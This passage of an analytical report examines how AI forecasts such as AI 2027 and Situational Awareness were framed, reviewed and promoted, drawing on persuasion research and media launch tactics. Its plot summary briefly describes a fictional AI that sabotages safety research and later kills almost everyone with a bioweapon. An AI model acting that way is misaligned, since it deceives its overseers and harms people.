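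Specific predictions are less likely to be accurate, because every added detail is another chance to be wrong. A story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has only an 11 percent chance of getting all ten right. Lifland told AXRP that the team accepted this trade-off. For example, they forced themselves to choose particular goals for the story's misaligned AI, although he recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Readers who expect a forecast to describe the most probable future in every detail will find this strange, and hostile readers can always single out the least likely part.

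### What 2027 meant

The year in the title caused the most confusion. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was about 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, but it had moved later by the time they published. By then his median for the superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. Alexander acknowledged the problem on launch day by subtitling his introductory blog post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but the subtitle was much less prominent than the website's name.

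The team's defence was that 2027 was its mode, the single most likely year. A median is the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can be years apart, as they are in this invented forecast for the arrival of AGI:

| Year | Chance of arriving then | Chance of arriving by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| **2027 (mode)** | **20%** | **30%** |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
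| **2029 (median)** | **10%** | **55%** |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly name 2027 as the most likely year for AGI to arrive, while also thinking it 70 percent likely that AGI would not have arrived by the end of that year. The median is later than 2027 because there is a limit to how early AGI can come but hardly any limit to how late.

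A story made up of likely events tends to end up near the mode. AI Futures Project gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and an outbreak of public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance of happening and slowing AI down. None is likely enough to be included in the story. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent, so at least one delay is more likely than not. The real chance of a delay would be lower, since a war over Taiwan would probably also crash the market, but the scenario would still be faster than the authors' median expectation.

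Few people outside forecasting think in these terms, and many took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the title had made people focus on timing more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median. He didn't entirely regret it, because he thought many readers had rightly come to believe that AGI could arrive quickly. The clarifying note went up on the website only in November 2025, more than seven months after the launch.

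A second round of confusion followed when the AI Futures Project released new, later forecasts that winter. In January 2026, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to coverage that compared the old mode with the new medians, as the Washington Post had done. That comparison exaggerates how much the authors changed their minds. Several newspapers also attributed figures based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said that the team had predicted 2027 and now seemed to have been too optimistic. It included Kokotajlo's qualification but called 2027 a "central estimate", which is closer to a median than a mode.

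These stories embarrassed the authors, but they also put *AI 2027* back in the news nine months after its release. A forecast with no year in its name would have been much harder to turn into a headline about a missed or postponed deadline. The team apparently still thought a year was worth including, since it called its next scenario *AI 2040*.

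## Storytelling and authors' reputations

Lifland wrote the first version of *AI 2027* in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with a little help from Kokotajlo. He told AXRP that many of its features survived but the final text was much better written. Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI policy group, joined about six months later, and the three worked on every part of the scenario for the next nine months. Kokotajlo provided the overall vision and much of the plot. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security and on the parts of the story that used them.

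Alexander volunteered on the project from October 2024 and spent much less time on it than the others. He rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging, and Lifland called him "probably a very large contributor to the success". The website's author list, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Alexander with the fun parts of the story and everyone else with the boring parts. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander disclaimed credit for the forecast and for most of the writing. These accounts are consistent if he changed relatively little of the text but changed the parts people remember. All of them come from the team, and none includes a test of how readers responded to an earlier draft.

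The published story alternates between technical explanation, jokes and plot. In 2025, AI assistants offer to order burritos, and the tasks they bungle amuse people online. By late 2026, people are arguing over whether AI is bigger than smartphones or bigger than fire. Early one morning in February 2027, a monitoring program detects an odd data transfer, and it turns out Chinese spies have stolen OpenBrain's best model. Most of the human characters have job titles but no names. The closest thing to a main character is a series of AI models, Agent-0 to Agent-5, each more capable than the last.

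Lifland argued that a realistic forecast needs surprises, just as a plot does. In his example, a shock with a 3 percent chance of happening each month never appears in a story built from the most likely events, but it has a 52 percent chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴). He thinks the team probably should have included more such shocks. This is a good argument for having some twists, but it doesn't help readers tell whether a given twist was included for realism or excitement.

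### Two endings

The story splits into two endings in late 2027. OpenBrain's staff have found signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody has leaked a memo about it to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and it works.

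AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why a forecast should have two endings when its authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland, thinking back to the main reasons, said the team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions led to it. They also worried that publishing only the catastrophe would make them seem overconfident, and they hoped that showing both outcomes would appeal to a wider range of readers.

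The team struggled to write a believable happy ending. For a while it tried to give humanity more than two or three months to make its AI safe, but it couldn't find a version in which governments behaved realistically. The slowdown ending therefore depends on luck, and Lifland said all the authors would agree that the people in it could not have been very confident of surviving. Readers of the story alone could easily miss this. The two-ending format made the authors seem less certain of disaster, but it may also have made some readers too hopeful, because two endings side by side can look equally likely.

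A little evidence suggests that the good ending matters for persuasion. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment on climate communication, people considered one future in which society acted on climate change and another in which it did not. Their support for climate policy was more closely related to how positively they felt about the good future (coefficient 0.62) than to how they felt about the bad one (−0.22). But this analysis was exploratory, and people who already support climate policy probably find the good future more attractive.

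### Reading on, feeling close, retelling

Lifland believes that a scenario makes a risk feel more pressing than an abstract argument does, and that people are more willing to read a scenario to the end. AI Futures Project told a reader that its first aim was to be correct, its second was to write clearly and engagingly, and its third was perhaps to target powerful groups.

Experiments on whether stories hold an audience are hard to find. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experimental comparisons involving films, television and radio. In several of the studies, participants enjoyed stories more than factual versions of the same material. However, none of the experiments that compared the two formats let people choose not to watch or listen, as visitors to a website can choose not to read. Most visitors to ai-2027.com left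 long before they could have reached the ending.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the feeling of closeness more directly in *The As-If Machine*. They had people write a short story with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. Across two experiments with about 1,900 participants, people who wrote a story felt closer to the risk than those who read an expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for an attack on satellites. The effect on policy views was less consistent. Writing a story shifted them more than reading the expert's story did, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where people who already knew the subject hardly changed their minds.

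Both groups had encountered a story, so the extra closeness most likely came from the story being about the participant. *AI 2027* gives everybody the same story, set mainly in laboratories and government offices. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that relevance to people's own lives explained much more of the change in attitudes than immersion in the story did. "Something Big Is Happening" addresses readers directly about their jobs, so it may have had an advantage.

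An early date is not enough to alarm people. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang, in which some Americans read that job-threatening AI was imminent and others read that it was a long way off. The first group was not significantly more worried. The survey was in March 2024, when far fewer people had used capable AI, so the result might be different now. It still suggests that *AI 2027* needed a story as well as the date in its title to alarm readers.

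Stories are also easier to remember, which helps people retell them. A person who has forgotten every number in *AI 2027* can still explain that a company automates its own research, China steals the AI, the people in charge ignore a warning and everyone dies. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024) found in experiments that the effect of a statistic on people's beliefs faded by 73 percent within a day, compared with 32 percent for a story.

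This can be a problem when the story is wrong. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that false stories continued to influence people's beliefs even when false numbers had little or no effect. *AI 2027* was a forecast rather than a falsehood, but when its authors revise their dates, people may similarly update the year and keep believing the rest of the story.

### How much stories persuade

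Several teams have pooled experiments on whether stories change minds, and the answer depends on what the story is compared with. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, compared seeing a story with not seeing one. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, compared stories with factual messages. Rahmani and colleagues made both comparisons. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a 2015 meta-analysis, covers health messages.

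| The story's competitor | Meta-analysis | Story's advantage, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No message, or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.24 |
| No story | Braddock and Dillard | About 0.35 (beliefs) |
| A message without a story | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.23, not statistically significant |
| A message without a story | Oschatz and Marker | 0.14 at once, 0.16 later |
| A message without a story | *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* | About 0.13 |

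An advantage of 0.14 is small. If one person reads a story and another reads a factual message, the story reader will be more persuaded about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

Stories' advantage also shrinks in conditions that resemble those of *AI 2027*. Oschatz and Marker found that stories changed attitudes and intentions more than factual messages did but had almost no advantage in changing beliefs (0.02 when measured immediately), and a forecast is mainly an attempt to change beliefs. In follow-up tests weeks or months later, the advantage was 0.36 in the laboratory, based on only four studies, and 0.11 in the field. Rahmani and colleagues compared stories against either no message or an unrelated one and found a similar gap, with an effect of 0.32 in the laboratory and a statistically insignificant 0.11 in the field.

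Evidence is mixed on whether written stories have weaker effects than filmed ones. The 2015 meta-analysis found a significant effect for audio and video but not for print, while Oschatz and Marker's immediate results tended to favor print.

Whether stories persuade better than statistics also depends on the subject. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, concluded from 61 papers that anecdotes are more persuasive than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, for example because a threat is severe or affects them personally, and less persuasive when engagement is low. Human extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, but many people don't feel that AI threatens them personally, so it is unclear whether the story in *AI 2027* would persuade readers more than statistics would.

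O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, including whether to tell a story. The better option typically had only a small advantage on average, and it could easily be the worse one in any single case. *Situational Awareness* and Shumer's essay both spread very widely as arguments rather than stories.

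Most of these experiments used short messages, often about health, and none used anything like a forecast the length of a short book. Still, they give little reason to think that a story is much more convincing than a good explanation once someone has agreed to read it. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract a large and varied audience. If so, Alexander's rewriting probably did more to increase *AI 2027*'s readership than to increase the share of readers it convinced.

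### The authors as a reason to read

Most people can't check a forecast about AI research, so they look at who made it. The website describes Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI researcher whose earlier predictions have held up well, and mentions that he has appeared in the TIME100 and the New York Times. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Alexander lacked comparable expertise in AI but had a large readership. He wrote that he hoped his "celebrity" would make people listen to Kokotajlo, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor sitting beside an expert on famine.

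Alexander also made the boldest claim about Kokotajlo's record. He wrote "He got it all right" about the 2021 scenario, then immediately qualified this. Two events had happened earlier than predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. A predicted rise in AI propaganda had not happened, and the last year or so of the forecast was still in the future. The scenario was impressive even with these mistakes, because Kokotajlo wrote it before ChatGPT existed.

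The forecasting record is weaker evidence for *AI 2027* than the slogan suggests. Alexander was on the team, so he was not an independent judge. One good forecast may also be partly luck, especially when people notice the forecaster because the forecast succeeded. A record of predicting gradual progress doesn't show that a forecaster can predict what happens after AI starts to improve itself. Lifland's ranking has a similar limit, since a leaderboard can score only questions that already have answers.

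Reputations affected what journalists noticed. Newspapers attributed Lifland's later forecasts to Kokotajlo, even though a label beside the graphs identified them as Lifland's. Lifland blamed the mistake on Kokotajlo's greater prominence and thought it better to display Kokotajlo's numbers. The mistake shows that the press was more interested in Kokotajlo, but not how many people would have read the same text by unknown writers.

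### A few hundred people

Aschenbrenner made his inside knowledge part of the argument. According to Fortune, the introduction to *Situational Awareness* described a future that only a few hundred people could see, "most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs". He wrote that everyone else had "not the faintest glimmer of what is about to hit them". He compared the few hundred to the small number of people who understood COVID-19 in early 2020, bought masks and bet against the stock market.

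This flatters readers, who can join the few hundred by finishing the essay, and gives them a reason to share it before everyone else catches up. It is also hard to argue with, because anyone who disagrees can seem like someone who doesn't get it. Yet a representative of Aschenbrenner told Fortune that his discussions of AI trends, including those in the essay, relied on public information, so his time at OpenAI probably did more to give readers a reason to trust the analysis than to provide them with new facts.

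The essay also has some of a story's appeal. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used an excerpt in its survey of AI experts because it offered a "vivid, emotionally resonant scenario". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that his first reaction was "Oh man, another one". After reading it, he thought a general or national security official would see it and demand action.

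At the same time, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest in companies that would benefit from AGI. The fund managed more than $1.5 billion by the time of Fortune's profile. Several former OpenAI colleagues described the essay as hype repackaged into a pitch for the fund. Some AI safety researchers thought he had sold out by turning their warnings into a reason to invest. A former OpenAI researcher said that many people who agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments disapproved of raising money from AGI hype, "even if the hype is justified".

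Aschenbrenner declined to comment to Fortune, but others defended him. Sholto Douglas said that the fund gave his friend a credible voice in finance and showed that he was willing to back his views with his own money. A spokesperson said that Aschenbrenner had invested almost all his wealth in the fund. This is decent evidence that he believes the forecast, but he still has a conflict of interest, because he also earns more if other investors come to believe it. The fund's 47 percent return in the first half of 2025 shows that he picked stocks well for six months, which he could have done without being right about superintelligence.

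### Thriller technique as a substitute for evidence

Critics of *AI 2027* object that its spies, leaked memos and 'famous blogger' prose make a chain of guesses feel like an account of events, though nobody has accused its team of using the scenario to sell a fund. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Three Best Pieces of Writing About AI in 2026* (2026) complained that the viral essays of that winter were fiction without a label, but even a clearly labelled scenario can make guesses feel like events. The thriller plot may also have misled some readers. People who mainly remember that China stole the AI could conclude that the United States should go faster, but in the scenario's race ending, going faster leads to everyone's death.

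Lifland defended the storytelling by arguing that vague warnings are worse. Many people had said that AI might take over, but few had worked through how it would happen, and a concrete story gives critics particular steps to reject. He accepted several of titotal's technical criticisms but disagreed with almost everything titotal wrote about the value of such an exercise. Alexander likewise hoped the scenario would at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree", and cited the research supplements as evidence that it rested on more than a good plot.

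The supplements reasonably answer the charge that the team had no evidence, although they explain the story's dates better than they justify them. The hope for specific disagreement was only partly met. Lifland was disappointed that so little high-quality work built on *AI 2027*, given how much attention it received. Some people wrote thoughtful responses, and a few submitted their own scenarios, but he found those less exciting than the team had hoped.

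## Newspaper exclusives, podcasts and early readers

Lifland was happier with the amount of attention *AI 2027* received. He told AXRP that it exceeded the team's median expectation and was perhaps at his 90th percentile. The team had arranged much of the early attention. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025 alongside a New York Times article, a three-hour podcast interview and a post on Alexander's blog. *Situational Awareness* had also come out with a long podcast interview. In both cases, the authors had to show people their work before the launch.

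### How exclusives and embargoes work

In an exclusive, the author gives one newspaper or podcast early access, and in return the outlet covers the document at launch. An embargo can include any number of outlets that agree not to publish before a set time. For a launch at 9 a.m. on a Thursday, an author might ask reporters the week before whether they accept the embargo, send the text to those who do, and answer their questions. Their articles then all appear on Thursday morning. The two arrangements overlap when the only reporter with an early copy also agrees to wait for the launch.

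An embargo gives reporters time to read. Without one, they have a reason to skim, because the first to publish gets much of the audience, and nobody can cover a 165-page monograph well in a morning. A reporter who breaks an embargo rarely faces a legal penalty but probably won't get the next document early. An exclusive offers an outlet more, because no rival will have the story that day, so an editor is more likely to send a photographer and feature the article prominently. But the author risks losing coverage elsewhere, since other outlets may not want to follow a competitor's story. The AI Futures Project took that risk when it gave Axios an exclusive on *AI 2040*. Under either arrangement, the author normally has no right to approve the article.

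Timing matters more for a document that nobody is waiting for. Reporters know weeks ahead when a central bank will announce its interest rates, but they had no reason to expect a scenario from a new nonprofit. Someone who hears about it once is unlikely to set aside two hours to read it, but might do so after seeing it in a newspaper, on a podcast and on a favourite blog in one day. Social platforms also tend to show a post to more people when the first viewers react quickly. If a podcast comes out a month before the document, its listeners have nothing to read or share. By a month after the document's release, other outlets may regard the subject as old news.

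These are reasons to coordinate a launch, but they don't guarantee a large audience.

### *Situational Awareness*, June 2024

In the podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released on 4 June 2024, Patel told listeners that his guest was releasing a series called *Situational Awareness* "today". They had almost certainly recorded the conversation earlier. Aschenbrenner said that Nvidia's first blockbuster earnings call was "exactly a year ago today", and that call took place on 24 May 2023. If he meant this literally, they recorded the interview on 24 May 2024, 11 days before its release. Patel also joked that OpenAI's latest model could no longer talk like Scarlett Johansson, which fits that date because OpenAI had withdrawn a voice resembling hers a few days before.

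Patel therefore knew the main arguments well before the public did. He had probably seen a draft, since he describes the episode in his notes as based on the essays, though he could have learned the ideas in conversation.

The interview lasted about four and a half hours. Patel announced it on X on launch day. Aschenbrenner shared it on his site, For Our Posterity, in a post titled *Dwarkesh podcast on SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, and the episode notes linked to the essays, so each release advertised the other.

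The interview also contained news. Aschenbrenner spent about 15 minutes on what had happened at OpenAI and 11 on his new investment firm. He repeated a claim that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to sell AGI by starting a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He said he had heard this from several people but had not seen the memo. Claims like these gave people a reason to discuss the interview even if they weren't interested in a forecast about computing power.

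Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long weekly summaries of AI news, first published a post of quotations from the monograph, then went through the podcast with timestamps in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He planned a third post for his own response and other people's reactions. Mowshowitz thought Aschenbrenner was "dangerously wrong" about the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, and worried that the investment firm might make matters worse. But he also thanked Aschenbrenner for setting out his beliefs in such detail and called him a worthy opponent. Although Mowshowitz disagreed with the argument, his posts gave it good publicity by presenting a large part of it to his readers.

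### *AI 2027*, April 2025

The AI Futures Project also included newspaper coverage in the same plan. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, visited Kokotajlo and Lifland at their small office in Berkeley the week before the launch. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reprints his article, with a photograph of the pair that the Times took on 27 March. The original article's web address, listed in the show notes of the YouTube channel AI Explained, contains the date 3 April.

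Roose described Kokotajlo writing the stages of AI progress on a whiteboard. He also quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had reviewed the report and thought it lacked a basis in scientific evidence. Farhadi probably had an early copy too, unless he read it on the morning of the launch. Roose mentions no embargo or exclusive, but he visited the week before the launch and published on the day, so he had very likely agreed to wait.

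Patel was also involved early. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion* he told listeners that Kokotajlo and Alexander had "just launched today", but he also mentioned several earlier conversations with them, in which he had changed his mind three or four times. They are unlikely to have recorded the interview on launch day, because it runs to three hours and four minutes and would have taken time to edit. Kokotajlo recommended watching *Claude Plays Pokémon*, a livestream that began in late February 2025, so they must have recorded the interview in the five weeks or so before its release.

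The interview was Alexander's first podcast appearance, and Patel said he had long wanted him on the show. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that he had agreed to appear because he wanted to promote the scenario. He suggested a drinking game in which they took a sip whenever Patel asked about bottlenecks and a shot whenever Kokotajlo answered that his model already included them.

Supporters helped spread the announcement. Manuel reposted the introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum with Kokotajlo's permission and asked people to share the scenario, especially with sceptics and newcomers. Alexander had promised readers time to form their own opinions before he wrote more, and he published *My takeaways from AI 2027* on 8 April.

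### Readers before publication

AI Futures Project says on its About page that hundreds of people reviewed drafts of *AI 2027*, a larger number than the one on the front page. Habryka called it the most intense review he had seen for any large writing project, with dozens and perhaps hundreds of people commenting across dozens of revisions.

The tabletop exercises gave others a more memorable introduction to the scenario. Each lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who start in April 2027 of the story, shortly after the Chinese theft. Some sessions end with the AI following human intentions, others with it misaligned, and a few with a world war. There were roughly 25 sessions, so they had between 200 and 350 places in total. The players included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists, so some people in a position to spread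 the scenario had already played it out before it was published.

Several early readers went on to discuss it in public:

| Early reader | Before publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Played the exercise and commented on the website | Wrote two posts about it within about a week |
| Liv Boeree, podcast host | Played the exercise with Mowshowitz | Interviewed Kokotajlo on *Win-Win* |
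| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Reviewed the text | Recommended it in a quotation on the website |
| Steve Newman, writer on AI | Reviewed the text | Published a critique |
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | Reviewed the text | Replied to Newman |

Mowshowitz wrote one post about Patel's interview, which he called excellent in his weekly round-up, *AI 111 Giving Us Pause*, and another about everybody else's reactions. It would have been hard to write so much so quickly about such a long, unfamiliar text. Working on a draft may also make people want the finished version to succeed.

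Another early reader, Caroline Jeanmaire, who works on AI governance, recommended the scenario on LinkedIn as "essential reading" for people in AI policy, technical safety, corporate governance and national security. Her post also reached people who hated the scenario. One of them quoted the post in a forum thread called *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn*, where others mocked the scenario's graphs and its authors' photograph.

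Early readers could also publicise the scenario by arguing about it, as Newman and Greenblatt did. Newman pointed out that the team thought superintelligence would take about 100 years of research without help from AI, but expected AI to cut this to about a year. That works only if nearly every part of the research gets much faster, since one slow step would hold up the rest. Greenblatt answered that an AI better than the best human researchers could do any step they could. He thought the serious objection was that experiments would still need a lot of computing power. AI Futures Project endorsed Greenblatt's reply and linked to the whole exchange.

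Most of these people write or talk about AI for a living and would probably have covered the scenario anyway, so early access more likely made their coverage quicker and better informed than caused it. The long review did not make every part of the project reliable. The team later acknowledged that almost none of the reviewers had looked at the write-up of its timelines model, and that nobody had raised the objections titotal made after publication.

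### Six weeks of interviews

Patel's listeners tend to follow AI already. Over the next six weeks, Kokotajlo took the scenario to people who mostly didn't.

Kokotajlo appeared first on Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast that Roose hosts with Casey Newton. The episode, *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama* (2025), came out on 11 April and began with President Trump's tariffs, so people who tuned in for the week's main business story also heard about superintelligence. Kokotajlo had been on the show before, and Roose had interviewed him the previous year.

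Four days later, at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, Lawfare released its own interview with Kokotajlo and Lifland, hosted by Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas. Lawfare covers law and national security and publishes in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, so it was a good way to reach officials and policy staff. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) says in its episode notes that the report had "already elicited a lot of attention", which gave people a reason to listen. Frazier also interviewed Kokotajlo on Lawfare about *AI 2040*, and asked for a summary of the older scenario for anyone who had been "living under a rock".

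Glenn Beck, a conservative talk-show host, has a very different audience. His company, Blaze Media, published *'Permanent dystopia'* (2025) on 24 April. It led with a "reckless race" between AI companies to build an "army of geniuses". Kokotajlo told Beck that the heads of those companies openly intended to build superintelligence. Listeners could follow a story about powerful companies doing something dangerous without caring about forecasting methods.

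Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, published an interview with Kokotajlo on 15 May (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Douthat had read the scenario quickly when it came out and had dark thoughts for about two hours, until tariffs, the new pope and his children distracted him. He asked how Kokotajlo coped psychologically with expecting the world to change so completely. He also questioned the speed of the robot boom, arguing that even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains. Having written about zoning, he expected a delay of five to ten years. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but thought that governments would remove the obstacles because they feared falling behind China.

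The writers Nate Silver and Maria Konnikova, both serious poker players, also discussed the scenario on their podcast *Risky Business*, without a guest from the team. Silver doubted that AI could manipulate people so easily, since good poker players learn to resist manipulation. Konnikova replied that resisting manipulation is easier in poker, where everybody knows the others are trying to deceive them. Members of the team also gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

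An interview can lead people to a document even if they never listen to the interview. Vance later told Douthat that he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on" but hadn't listened to the episode. The day after the interview, a neuroscience group at the University of California, San Francisco, linked to the scenario in *Radically unpredictable times* (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, 2025) and called its design "amazing". The group paired Douthat's interview with another Times article, published on 16 May, which argued that AGI was unlikely to arrive soon.

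Kokotajlo also used interviews to correct the date in the title, but the published pieces still featured 2027. He recalled explaining to Roose that 2027 was his most likely year rather than his median. Roose's article nonetheless quoted him predicting AI better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". Kokotajlo told Douthat that his current guess was more like 2028, but the Times ran the interview under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

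### The podcast's share of the traffic

The AI Futures Project published an audience figure for only one of these appearances, Patel's interview. In the first few weeks, 166,000 people watched it, while almost a million visited the website. Viewers would have made up about 17 percent of the site's visitors if all of them had opened it, and less than 2 percent if one in ten had. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, but a generous one for a link in a video description.

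The 166,000 figure excludes people who listened in audio apps, but including them is unlikely to bring the interview's audience to 5 million. It would have needed that many people to supply half of the site's early traffic, at one visit for every ten people. Some viewers found the interview through the scenario or Alexander's post, so overlap between the interview's audience and the site's doesn't show that the podcast sent people to the site.

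Later figures also suggest that most people who visited *AI 2027* in its first year didn't find it through the interview. In June 2026, Glasp, a site that collects video transcripts, showed 333,200 YouTube views for the interview, about twice the early count. The count for the scenario's website had already grown roughly fivefold by December 2025. The two counts aren't exactly comparable.

The interview could also have brought in people who never watched it, through a summary by Mowshowitz or a conversation between journalists, and Patel's count wouldn't include them. These indirect effects could be much larger than the direct ones, but the published totals don't show where the site's visitors came from, so nobody outside the project can separate the indirect effects from those of the Times article, Alexander's blog or posts on X.

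### Friends and sympathetic hosts

Some readers disliked the promotion of *AI 2027*, which they saw as a huge publicity campaign for a piece of storytelling. Habryka replied that the publicity came only after a long technical discussion of the drafts. That is a fair defence of the text, but a separate problem is that many of the people recommending these documents already knew and liked the authors.

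Patel began the Aschenbrenner interview by calling him "my friend". In the same introduction, he named the investors behind Aschenbrenner's firm, who included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. Later in the episode, he mentioned dinners at which Aschenbrenner, Douglas and a few others helped him think of questions for his other guests. Douglas later defended Aschenbrenner's fund to Fortune.

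The people around *AI 2027* had similarly close ties. Alexander told Patel that many members of the team were "kind of my heroes". He disclosed on his blog that he had done unpaid writing and publicity work for them. He also disclosed there that the trading firm Jane Street, a sponsor of the podcast, had once sponsored his previous blog. Mowshowitz told his readers that he had been involved early. He also said that the project had been his first choice when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on AI risk, on a round of grants.

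These disclosures are unusually full, and anyone who saw or heard all of them could judge the recommendations accordingly, but most people probably came across only one or two. Someone who saw Patel, Alexander and Mowshowitz praise the scenario in the same week could easily mistake their praise for three independent opinions, although all three had talked to the team or worked with it beforehand. A coordinated launch makes this mistake more likely because it is meant to make several recommendations appear at once.

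Some sympathetic hosts still asked hard questions. Patel said he had started out sceptical, and he spent about an hour of the *AI 2027* conversation on whether an intelligence explosion was possible and how much a superintelligence could do for science. Roose told readers that he agreed with the team that powerful AI was coming soon, but he doubted that superhuman coders would automatically acquire the other skills needed for general intelligence. Kokotajlo later appeared on a live episode of Hard Fork with Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to change society much more slowly. Beck and Douthat were not part of the AI safety community, so the complaint applies much better to launch day than to the weeks that followed.

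Alexander later reminded readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412* that he was not an employee of the AI Futures Project and did not represent it. He wrote that going on Patel's podcast as part of the launch had probably made him seem more central to the team's work than he was. He still agreed with the forecasts, with some caveats, but he stopped writing for the project's blog. He explained that the team thought hard about its public image, whereas he was "more of a loose cannon" and sometimes praised its members more than they wanted.

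## Essays posted directly on X and Substack

Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening", posted on X, and Citrini's "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", posted on the newsletter platform Substack, had no coordinated launch. Neither had a purpose-built website, a podcast interview on the morning of publication or any known press exclusive. Most of the press coverage came after the essays were already popular, and much of it was about their popularity.

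### A letter to the family

Shumer, then 26, was spending Super Bowl weekend with his parents when he tried to explain what the latest AI models could do. His father is a lawyer who hopes to retire before AI transforms the profession, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. Shumer looked for something to show his parents but found only writing "for nerds by nerds", he told New York magazine in an interview excerpted in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026). He wrote his own explanation and posted it on Tuesday, 10 February, a few days after OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models.

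Shumer's essay reads like a long letter from a relative. He asks the reader to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper would have seemed to spend too much time in a strange corner of the internet. He admits he has been giving friends the "polite, cocktail-party version" of what is happening in AI because the honest version makes him sound mad. His main evidence is his own job, where he describes an app to an AI in plain English, leaves for four hours and returns to find it finished. He warns that lawyers, accountants and doctors are about to have the same experience.

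Aschenbrenner had also compared AI insiders to the people who saw the pandemic coming, but Shumer wrote for people outside the field. Readers could follow the comparison without a chart or any knowledge of computing, because they remembered how quickly life changed in spring 2020. John Coogan, who co-hosts the technology talk show TBPN, strongly objected to it. In *AI Is Not Covid*, he pointed out that anyone could catch the virus, whereas better coding tools would affect some jobs long before others. A surgeon he knows, for example, might get a cheaper booking system, but patients would still want the surgeon to operate.

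Much of the essay is practical advice: pay $20 a month for a good model, practise with it for an hour a day, build up savings, and rethink what to tell the children about careers. Readers can therefore forward it as help rather than as an alarm, and Shumer ends by asking them to send it to someone they care about. He told New York magazine that friends outside the technology industry had seen it going around their offices. The plain, conversational prose also suits audio, and Lanos describes a podcast episode in which the host, Cal Fussman, read the essay aloud.

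Shumer told the magazine that he hadn't expected anything close to this response. The scale may well have surprised him, but he was an experienced promoter. His personal website offers to use his audience to "shift startup trajectories" and lists "viral growth stories", including a post about the chip company Groq that he links to a doubling of its valuation. Before publishing the essay, he also pitched it to Sharon Goldman, an AI reporter at Fortune, who later wrote that she was glad she hadn't read a draft, according to *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*.

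Fortune ran a shortened version at 9:22 on Wednesday morning, and its editor-in-chief praised the essay. The post on X was already doing very well, so the republication can't have started the spread. But it let people without an X account read the argument under a business magazine's name, and many of them might otherwise have dismissed it as a stranger's post.

### How X and Substack distribute long texts

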